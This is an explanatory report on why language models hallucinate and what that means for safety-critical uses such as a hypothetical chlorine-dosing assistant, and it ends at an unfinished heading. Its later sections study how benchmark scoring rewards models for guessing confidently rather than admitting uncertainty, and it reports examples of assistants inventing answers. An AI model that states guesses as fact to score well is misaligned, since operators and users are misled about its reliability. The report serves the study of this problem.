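# Language models in safety-critical systems: hallucination, reliability and regulation

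## Language models, hallucination and safety-critical systems

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people now use the same models to work with medical notes and maintenance records and to answer engineers' questions about machinery. Some of what the models write is false but reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

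In most office work a hallucination wastes time or money, but in a hospital or a chemical plant it could injure someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. That conclusion covers many models and uses, so deciding about one model in one job requires more detail, starting with how the model generates text.

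### How a language model produces an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model receives these tokens rather than the letters inside them, which is why models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A number such as "2.5" also reaches the model as one or more tokens.

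The network then processes all the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's illustration, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The loop stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a wrong word early in an answer influences everything after it.

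*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over strings of text, and an answer as one sample from that distribution. The model generates an answer in steps, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. Two calls with the same prompt can return different answers, and the definition does not guarantee that either is correct.

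How much the answers vary depends on the sampling rule. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. More commonly, it draws a token at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example above, "participants" starts out 1.33 times as likely as "women". At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio grows to 1.78, and at 2 it shrinks to 1.15. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable without making them safer. If the most probable continuation is false, greedy decoding will return the same falsehood every time.

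The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so as to make each actual next token more probable. The objective, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), is to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

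Truth does not appear in this formula. It enters only to the extent that people tend to write true things, which is often enough to make the models useful. (Why falsehoods survive the process, and come out sounding confident, is a statistical question of its own.)

Developers then train the model further on feedback. People write good answers or rank the model's attempts, and the training raises the probability of answers like the preferred ones. Other feedback is automatic. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution and returns a reward, and the training maximises the expected reward. Automatic feedback suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but a judgement about an ambiguous entry in a shift log has no obvious answer key. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training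 and from extra computation at the time of use. "Reasoning" models use that computation to generate intermediate steps, also by sampling tokens, before the final answer.

### An invented example: the chlorine assistant

In a hypothetical water treatment plant, an assistant built on a language model reads operators' end-of-shift notes and sensor values such as the flow through the plant and the chlorine remaining in the treated water. On request, it recommends a chlorine dose in milligrams per litre and explains why in a sentence or two. The assistant is not connected to the dosing pump, so the operator reads the recommendation and sets the pump. Too little chlorine lets disease-causing organisms survive, and far too much can make people ill.

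The plant is fictional, but the proposal is plausible. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other security agencies, includes recommendations that support operators' decisions among its possible uses of AI. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. The agencies are much more cautious about language models, which they typically place on the business side of a plant and which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The invented assistant is a borderline case because it formally decides nothing. It is less clear how much that formality matters if the operator accepts nearly every recommendation.

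### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination here means a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its given source does not support. Researchers usually call a false statement about the world a factuality hallucination. The chlorine assistant would make this error if it wrote that chlorine disinfects better as the water becomes more alkaline, when it actually disinfects less well. A faithfulness hallucination departs from a text that the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. At the plant, the assistant's summary might say that a pump ran all night when the log recorded that it stopped at two in the morning.

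Faithfulness to a source does not guarantee factuality, or vice versa. If an operator typed the wrong flow into the log, a faithful summary repeats the error. A model can also add a true fact that the log does not contain, which makes the statement correct but unsupported. The difference matters for testing because a checker can judge faithfulness from the document and the answer alone, but needs an outside authority to judge factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that Augenstein and colleagues argued in 2024, on roughly these grounds, for treating factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. That scheme may well be cleaner for researchers. But either kind of error can lead an operator to set a pump wrongly, which is a reason to keep one word for both and to say which kind a given test measured.

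Papers on hallucination do not define the term consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues seem clearly right on this point, because a confident error gives the reader no warning, unlike an abstention such as "I don't know".

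They also divide confident errors into two kinds, using a test that anyone can run. The test repeats the question in other words or with other sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model could evidently produce the right answer. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. In their experiments, about ten rewordings gave stable labels. Existing remedies corrected semantic illusions far more often than confabulations, so a plant that counts the two together could easily misjudge how much a better prompt will help.

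The older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are best avoided because their meanings differ between fields. In the research literature, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied source and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, written by safety engineers at a German research institute, uses "extrinsic" for the misreporting of supplied information and "intrinsic" for errors that arise inside the model. Someone who moves between the two fields will take some results to mean almost the opposite of what was intended.

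A third error, omission, falls outside the definition of hallucination. Suppose the night shift logged a fault in the chlorine sensor, which has been reading low since someone cleaned it. The assistant summarises the log, leaves that line out and recommends a higher dose. Every sentence in the summary may be true and supported, so a count of hallucinations would be zero, yet the dose is too high. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. An operator can check a doubtful sentence against the log, but finding a missing one means reading the whole log, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

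### Safety-critical systems, hazards and failure rates

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could directly or indirectly injure or kill people. Engineers' definitions vary at the edges. The one in IEEE's *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the international engineering association, takes in serious damage to property and the environment as well, but it asks that the failure could *directly* cause the harm. Read strictly, that might let the chlorine assistant escape, because a person stands between it and the pump. Including indirect harm closes the gap. (Legal definitions draw the line in other places again.)

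The term "safety-critical" applies to a function, not a whole product. IEEE, for example, classes a car's anti-lock braking controller as safety-critical but not the infotainment system in the same car. Likewise, one language model could draft a water company's newsletter and recommend a treatment dose, but only the second use would be safety-critical.

Safety analysis starts from hazards. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) has a definition that is more useful here, treating a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are at their worst. At the plant, one hazard is water leaving with too little chlorine, which may make a town ill if the river is carrying sewage but may harm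 nobody if the river is clean. On this definition, a hallucination is a possible cause of the hazard, not the hazard itself. The analyst starts with the under-dosed water and works back to everything that could cause it, including a false statement, an omission, a keypad error and a blocked pump. Many hallucinations, such as the assistant getting the year of the plant's construction wrong, do not affect the water.

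To say how often a system fails, reliability engineers use the failure rate. Let $T$ be the moment at which a working item fails. The definition in Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017) amounts to

$$\lambda(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t < T \le t + \Delta t \mid T > t)}{\Delta t},$$

which is the probability of failing in the next short interval, given that the item still works, divided by the length of the interval. The unit may also be distance or cycles of operation where those make more sense than hours.

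Language models don't fit this definition well, because it describes something that works until it breaks. A model that has just hallucinated is unchanged and may answer the next question correctly. Researchers therefore report a hallucination rate, the share of outputs that they count as hallucinations, which is closer to a rate per cycle than to a rate per hour. Converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often people use the model. If two assistants give the same share of wrong answers, the one that operators consult ten times as often will produce ten times as many wrong answers in a year.

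Many of the best-known hallucinations come from uses where errors can be costly but are not safety-critical. Legal research is the standard example. An invented precedent can lose a client money and get the lawyer fined, but the other side can look the case up and a court can correct its mistake. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) similarly contrasts the financial losses that followed wrong answers in customer service with the physical danger of errors in automated sensing and movement, as in robotics. Evidence from law still helps show how models err, but it has little bearing on the consequences of an error in a safety-critical device such as a pump.

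The type of task also does not determine whether a language model is safe to use. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that producing the most plausible continuation works well for drafting, summarising and brainstorming but becomes a liability where safety rules admit no exceptions. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first needs a qualification, because even summarising a shift log becomes safety-critical if someone uses the summary to set a dose.

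### Other machine-learning systems, and numerical grounding

Industry used machine learning long before language models arrived, and three older types of system are the natural comparison. A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, it might label the vibration of a pump as normal or abnormal. A second type predicts a number, such as the chlorine level that a sensor will show in two hours. A controller takes an action, such as opening a valve a little further, then reads the sensors and chooses the next action. Some controllers learn their behaviour from data, while many follow formulas that an engineer wrote. Examples in CISA's guidance include small pre-trained models that run on local controllers and detect anomalies, and models that use stored plant data to predict when equipment will need maintenance.

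A system that predicts the chlorine level can be badly wrong, but two hours later a sensor reading can be compared with the prediction, and after a few thousand comparisons the plant's operators know roughly how large the typical error is. When the assistant writes "2.5 mg/L", it has sampled a few tokens. The figure may be very accurate, but nothing in how the model produced it ties it to a measurement.

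"Numerical grounding" is a convenient name for the missing built-in link between a system's output and a measured or calculated quantity whose error can be estimated. The term has no standard technical definition, and authors use it differently. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) calls a model numerically grounded if it maps numerals to the right values, treating 0.5 and 50% as the same quantity, and also does arithmetic correctly. In *Numerically Grounded Language Models for Semantic Error Correction*, Spithourakis, Augenstein and Riedel (2016) gave the model the value of each number in a text alongside the word itself. They trained it on clinical records from a London hospital, where the measurements helped it choose between phrases like "non dilated" and "severely dilated".

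A model could satisfy both of those definitions and still recommend a dose that isn't based on any reading from the plant. Grounding, as used here, is a property of the whole system. Suppose the operator has chosen a dose of 2 mg/L and the flow meter shows 10 million litres a day. Ordinary software can multiply the two and set the pump to 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, and if the meter is accurate to 2%, so is the calculated amount. The language model might also write "20 kilograms" in its explanation, but the 2% accuracy would apply to that figure only if the system had copied it from the calculation.

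## How language models fail differently from other machine learning

The effect of missing numerical grounding is clearest when two systems at the same plant make errors on the same day. Suppose the plant also runs a model that predicts what the chlorine residual, the amount left in the water after treatment, will be in two hours. At noon it predicts 1.2 mg/L, but at two o'clock the sensor reads 0.8, so the prediction was 0.4 too high. If the plant must keep the residual above 0.5 mg/L and errors of 0.4 are common, an engineer can set the alarm to go off when the prediction falls to 0.9, which leaves a margin for such errors.

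At noon that day, the assistant writes that the operator should raise the dose to 2.5 mg/L because last night's rain has made the river dirtier. The dose may be wrong, or it may not have rained. Software can extract the dose from the sentence and reject anything above 4 mg/L, which would stop a dose of 25 mg/L but allow 2.5 mg/L when the right dose was 1.5 mg/L. Measuring the error in the dose requires a separate calculation of the right one, because the sensors only show the effect of the dose the operator actually set. No alarm limit applies to the claim about rain, and no unit exists for measuring how wrong it is.

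A conventional predictor can still be inaccurate. *Multiple Statistical Model Ensemble Predictions of Residual Chlorine in Drinking Water* (Onyutha, 2022) compared 15 statistical models, which individually explained between 13% and 66% of the variance in residual chlorine. A model that explains 66% has a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.66} \approx 0.58$ times the natural spread of the chlorine readings. At 13% the factor is 0.93, which is hardly better than predicting the average every time, and a language model might well be more accurate.

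Engineers can measure a conventional controller's errors before installing it. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) describes a controller that calculates chlorine injections from equations for how water carries and uses up the chemical. In simulations with errors of up to 10% in the predicted water demand, and errors in the reaction rates, the concentration varied only slightly around its target of 2.0 mg/L. An engineer who thinks the demand errors could be larger can rerun the simulation with errors of up to 20%.

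### Can a written number have an error bar?

The plant could log a thousand of the assistant's doses, compare them with the controller's and publish the average difference. That average would be of limited use, because errors in generated numbers do not necessarily cluster around the right answer as a decent sensor's errors do.

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on several versions of the same arithmetic word problems, with the quantities written differently in each. Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% of one set correctly in the standard version, but only 69.9% with the quantities in a smaller unit. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it wrote "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers to the 1,000 converted problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, including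 99 by a factor of a thousand.

An average error would describe such a system poorly, but an alarm limit suits it well, because any sensible limit on chlorine stops a thousandfold overdose. The fault was also specific to one model, Mistral. The other four systems scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the same conversions, and Mistral's errors were concentrated in two of the four types of problem. The plant should therefore test the model it intends to use, with the units its operators actually write.

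### Open-ended outputs and invented inputs

A classifier that sorts pump vibrations into five categories can make 20 kinds of mistake, and an engineer can review them all and mark the dangerous ones. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible 20-token continuations. This figure is a little misleading, because nearly all of those continuations are gibberish and a model that predicts chlorine levels also has infinitely many possible outputs.

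More importantly, the predictor outputs a single number, so every error is either too high or too low. Physics also sets a lower and an upper limit on that number. *A Benchmark for Physics-informed Machine Learning of Chlorine Concentration States* (Hermes, Artelt and colleagues, 2025) describes models that cannot predict a negative concentration or one above the concentration at the injection point. Nobody can write an equivalent bound for a language model's sentences about the state of a river.

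Developers can make the model return only a number and a unit. This helps, although a check on the format alone would accept "3630 meters". An automated check can also introduce errors. In Atta-Duncan's test, the scoring program could not read numbers written in the form 1.494 × 10⁴. It at first marked Mistral right on only 0.5% of the problems in scientific notation, although 99.6% of the answers contained the correct value. Software that reads doses out of the assistant's text could fail in the same way.

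The two systems also differ in how they get their inputs. The chlorine predictor receives the flow as a signal from the meter. The meter may be faulty, but the predictor cannot replace its reading with another. A language model restates its inputs as it writes and can get them wrong. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists such errors in medical calculations, including taking the wrong value, unit or time from a patient's note and carrying on when a required input is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who examined answers about research papers found invented percentages and performance figures that the source documents did not support.

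Machine learning systems that are not generative can also respond to things that are not there. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), investigated "phantom braking" in a group of 695,000 Tesla cars, whose driver-assistance software slowed them suddenly when drivers could see nothing ahead. It counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The regulator identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without ruling out a defect.

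Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA (2025) stepped up an investigation of automatic emergency braking in an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks after reviewing 347 reports of possible false activations. Of those reports, 24 involved a crash and one involved a death. In this case and the previous one, the software apparently reacted to an obstacle that did not exist, though neither case concerns fully driverless cars.

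A phantom obstacle is similar to a hallucinated sensor reading. The practical difference is that the car's false detection is always of something in the road, and it changes the car's speed, which instruments record. The regulator could therefore count one kind of incident, and new Tesla incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026. A plant that wanted to track the assistant's fabrications would first have to recognise each one.

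### Confidence, fluency and wording

Other machine learning systems can also be overconfident. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings writes that computer vision very commonly mislabels objects with high confidence, for example by labelling a truck as a tank.

A classifier gives a numerical confidence score that engineers can check against its results. They can collect every image it labelled with 95% confidence, count how many labels were right, and rescale the score if only 80% were. The fluency of a language model's text provides no such score. The model does compute probabilities, but for individual tokens rather than for the truth of its claims. After "2.5", for example, it may give the token "mg" a probability close to 100% even if 2.5 mg is the wrong dose.

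Specialist training can increase the number of figures a model invents. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested a model on 240 samples before and after further training on financial material. The rate of invented figures written as sums of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%, and extra training in handling numbers raised it to 90.8%. Better training data might have avoided this, and one experiment doesn't show that specialist models are generally worse.

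The wording of a question also affects whether a language model answers it correctly. Atta-Duncan's five systems answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems correctly in their standard form, but between 84.8% and 98.1% correctly in every version. Vision systems seem to have a similar weakness, judging by the shadows in the Tesla complaints. A chlorine predictor would also fail on every input if someone connected a flow meter that reported in the wrong unit, but an engineer can settle the unit once, at installation. A language model has to handle new wording on every shift, because operators phrase their notes differently.

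### Where the randomness comes from

A trained neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with fixed weights. Cummings, who argues for keeping generative AI out of weapon control altogether, writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input, but this is not true of the networks themselves. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program multiplies the same two large matrices on a graphics processor 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time.

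Most of the variation enters afterwards, when software samples a token from the network's probabilities. Even the sampling is repeatable in principle, because it uses a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal write the output as

$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's probabilities given the input $S$, $D_\lambda$ is the sampling procedure with its settings, and $R$ is the state of the generator. If all of these and the numerical environment stay fixed, so does the answer.

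Cummings is much closer to the truth about the commercial services that people use, which can return different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where no random draw takes place. Thinking Machines Lab traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives zero, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. A server handles requests from several users together, and the size of that batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, so the plant's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

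Besides other users, a model's hardware and numerical precision can make its output vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines the effects of these two factors, which are often outside the user's control. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts, running one request at a time with sampling switched off, one of Mistral's answers still changed, from 33.79 to 33.7925.

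That change was harmless, and in a chlorine predictor a similar rounding error would normally be far smaller than the sensor's error. Rounding can matter more in a language model because a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, and all the text that follows depends on which token is chosen.

Plants that run their own model can remove much of this variation by using a deterministic mode. The one described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) slows the serving software by 34.35% on average, which seems acceptable for the chlorine assistant because it answers only a few questions a day. An investigator could then feed in the inputs from the night of an incident and see the same recommendation the operator saw.

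### Range of use and changes by the supplier

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers arrive at any machine-learning system by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and that its inner workings are too opaque for the detailed understanding safety engineers normally require. This objection applies as much to a neural network that predicts chlorine levels as to one that writes prose.

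The chlorine network's purpose is much easier to define than the assistant's. Hermes and colleagues built their benchmark from 18,000 simulated scenarios in three water networks. An engineer can compare today's flow with the flows in a dataset like this and distrust the prediction if today's flow is far outside their range. The assistant will accept a question about chlorine, a boiler or a chemical that the plant has never stocked, and may answer all three in the same tone. The plant has no defined range to test unless it writes down which questions the assistant may answer.

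Conditions can move outside a system's operating range even when that range is defined. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic signals and left some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. The outage disrupted Waymo's service even though the company operates in a limited number of cities. People nearby could at least see that the cars had stopped, but there is no such visible sign of failure when a language model confidently answers a question it is not suited to.

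Suppliers can also change the system after the plant has tested it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a method for detecting, from outputs alone, whether a provider has moved to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Suppliers of other machine learning systems also make remote changes. Tesla released updates in early 2022 that changed the software behind phantom braking, and NHTSA linked part of the earlier complaint pattern to the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But those updates had version numbers and dates, so the regulator could compare them with the complaints. A plant can get the same control by downloading a model and recording a digital fingerprint of its files, as Atta-Duncan did, or by negotiating a fixed version with the supplier. Without either, the plant may be relying on test results for a model that the supplier has since replaced.

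### Mathematical ability and traceable numbers

Cummings also writes that generative AI cannot reliably carry out mathematical computations on its own. Ni likewise lists the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 among the errors of state-of-the-art models. Both rely on research with older models. Current language models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the general claim that they cannot do mathematics is out of date.

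A language model's mathematical ability isn't enough reason to trust a chemical dose it recommends for water treatment. Even with perfect arithmetic, it will calculate the wrong dose from a flow reading that it made up. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can check a written proof line by line without knowing who wrote it, but nobody can tell whether a dose of 2.5 mg/L is right without knowing the flow and condition of the water.

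Copying numbers is a cleaner test because it involves no mathematics. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models lists of long decimal numbers and asked for code that contained every number exactly. With 100 numbers, 41% of the runs were perfect, and one model succeeded every time. With 300 numbers, none of the 2,200 runs was perfect, and 45% contained none of the numbers.

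Some decline is expected from probability alone. If a model copies each number correctly with probability $q$, it copies all $N$ with probability $q^N$, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time completes a list of 300 in about 74% of attempts. The observed fall was far steeper. However, Haque and colleagues could not rule out that some outputs had reached a length limit, several of the models were old, and no shift log contains 300 numbers with 20 decimal places. The result is more relevant to copying long calibration tables than to the assistant copying one flow reading, but an ordinary copy command does both without these errors.

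A system's numbers can be traced to their source if its language model calls a calculator or reads a sensor. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested one such design on 1,100 cases. A small language model extracted the inputs from a patient's note, and ordinary code did the calculation. This got 86.73% of the answers right, compared with 69.46% for a model of the same size that was also trained for the task but wrote the answers directly.

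Because the inputs were stored, Zhong and colleagues could also sort all 146 wrong answers by origin. In 80 cases, the model had extracted at least one input wrongly. In one, it did not count a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as having high cholesterol, so the patient's heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. The other 66 errors arose after the model had extracted every input correctly. In one, code written by another language model searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program used the wrong conversion and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

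That dose is 19% too low, an error few alarm limits would catch, and the program would repeat it for every patient on the same drug. But the error comes from a few readable lines of code, and a programmer can correct it for all of those patients by swapping the order of the lines.

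## Why language models state falsehoods confidently

Hallucinations come from the way a model is trained, so developers can't correct them with a small change to the code. In November 2025, researchers asked three chat assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which argues that pre-training produces such falsehoods and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages developers from removing them.

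### From writing statements to classifying them

A model that writes only true statements must in some sense be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem based on this intuition. Any language model can serve as a classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a statement valid if its probability is above a chosen threshold and an error otherwise, and its mistakes can then be counted.

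Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The classifier takes a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The threshold is $1/|E|$, the probability each falsehood would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over them. Then

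$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own outputs that are false and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies.

The factor of two arises because true statements and falsehoods each fill half of the test. Falsehoods have equal shares, so each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model places one above the threshold, it generates that falsehood with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, over twice its share of the test. The classifier can also fail by placing true statements below the threshold. Suppose these make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. A model that matches its training text will also put about 10% of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that 10% must be false, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold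 has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

The correction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. For a yes-or-no question it is so large that the bound is useless. The other correction, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. It measures calibration in a narrow sense, and pre-training tends to make it small. If the gap were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

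A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. The theorem allows this because the model's output looks nothing like the training text, so $\delta$ is close to one. The theorem therefore constrains models fresh from pre-training much more than finished assistants, whose developers change how they answer. A version with prompts also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. Real training text contains errors and real users ask unexpected things, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase the error rate.

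### Facts seen once

Some errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task, such as counting letters when its input is tokens. Others arise because there is no pattern to learn. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's.

For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the data mention birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions of a few celebrities and 200 of people who appear only once. One mention in five is of somebody who appears nowhere else in the data, so roughly one in five future questions will probably concern somebody new. The model may have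 memorised all 200 of the one-off birthdays. Its errors come from people it has never encountered, and the share of one-off facts is only a way to estimate how often it will be asked about them.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact seen once, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, which takes off about half a percentage point. With a billion examples the next term takes off another half point, leaving 19% before any allowance for $\delta$. With 10,000 examples the same term is 90 points and the bound is worthless.

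The estimate is also close to the best possible, because a calibrated model can have an error rate of almost exactly $s$. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs such a model, which memorises every answer in its training data. For people it has not seen, the model abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

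This model also explains the confident tone. Giving each of 365 dates an equal probability accurately expresses ignorance. But software then samples one of them, and the reader sees only "10 September", stated as plainly as in an obituary, without the probabilities that expressed the uncertainty.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained the models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (false statements as a share of all those generated) rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase that the headline estimate implies, but calibration also worsened, and the bound allows for fewer hallucinations when calibration is worse.

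Repeating some training examples can reduce hallucination by making the model overconfident about things it has seen. In one small network trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's assistants, the reduction was only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. Late repetition made those models worse.

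### What this means for a plant's own settings

The alarm limit on a plant's chlorine sensor may appear only in one commissioning report that no model developer has seen. The 20% figure is an average over questions that resemble the training text, so it does not apply to operators, who ask about their own plant all the time. If a setting is missing from the training data and follows no pattern, a model that answers anyway will nearly always be wrong.

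Many settings do follow a pattern, though, because manufacturers ship equipment with default values and engineers work to common standards. A model that has learned these will often guess correctly. But if a plant has changed its alarm limit for a good reason, the model may well give the default, and an experienced operator would find nothing odd about the answer.

Frequent repetition in the training data does not guarantee a correct answer either. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, but they have often invented books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model could also misstate a setting printed in ten manuals for the same reason.

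When the commissioning report is in the prompt, the model can read the answer there instead of recalling it from training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, since a system could check its answer against the text. Models still misreport documents, but the argument about facts seen once does not explain those errors.

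### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to remove these errors. Vempala said in a talk that this could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which he co-wrote, identifies the obstacle as the scoring of most tests, which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

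Under that rule, a guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model scores better by guessing whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a birthday, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would give, on average, ten correct answers and 3,640 false ones, and it would still outrank a model that always answered "I don't know". The same arithmetic applies during training if an automatic reward is given only for correct answers.

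Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how misleading the ranking can be.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers, which makes it the better choice for a water treatment plant.

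Most of the best-known tests of language models favor a model that guesses over one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's marking scheme could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair answer containing hallucinations a 5 or 6.

Guessing certainly maximises such a score. It is less clear how much the scores shape the models, because the paper does not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Developers seem able to resist the pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy. Still, developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and this probably has some effect. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in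 the test question itself as a remedy.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

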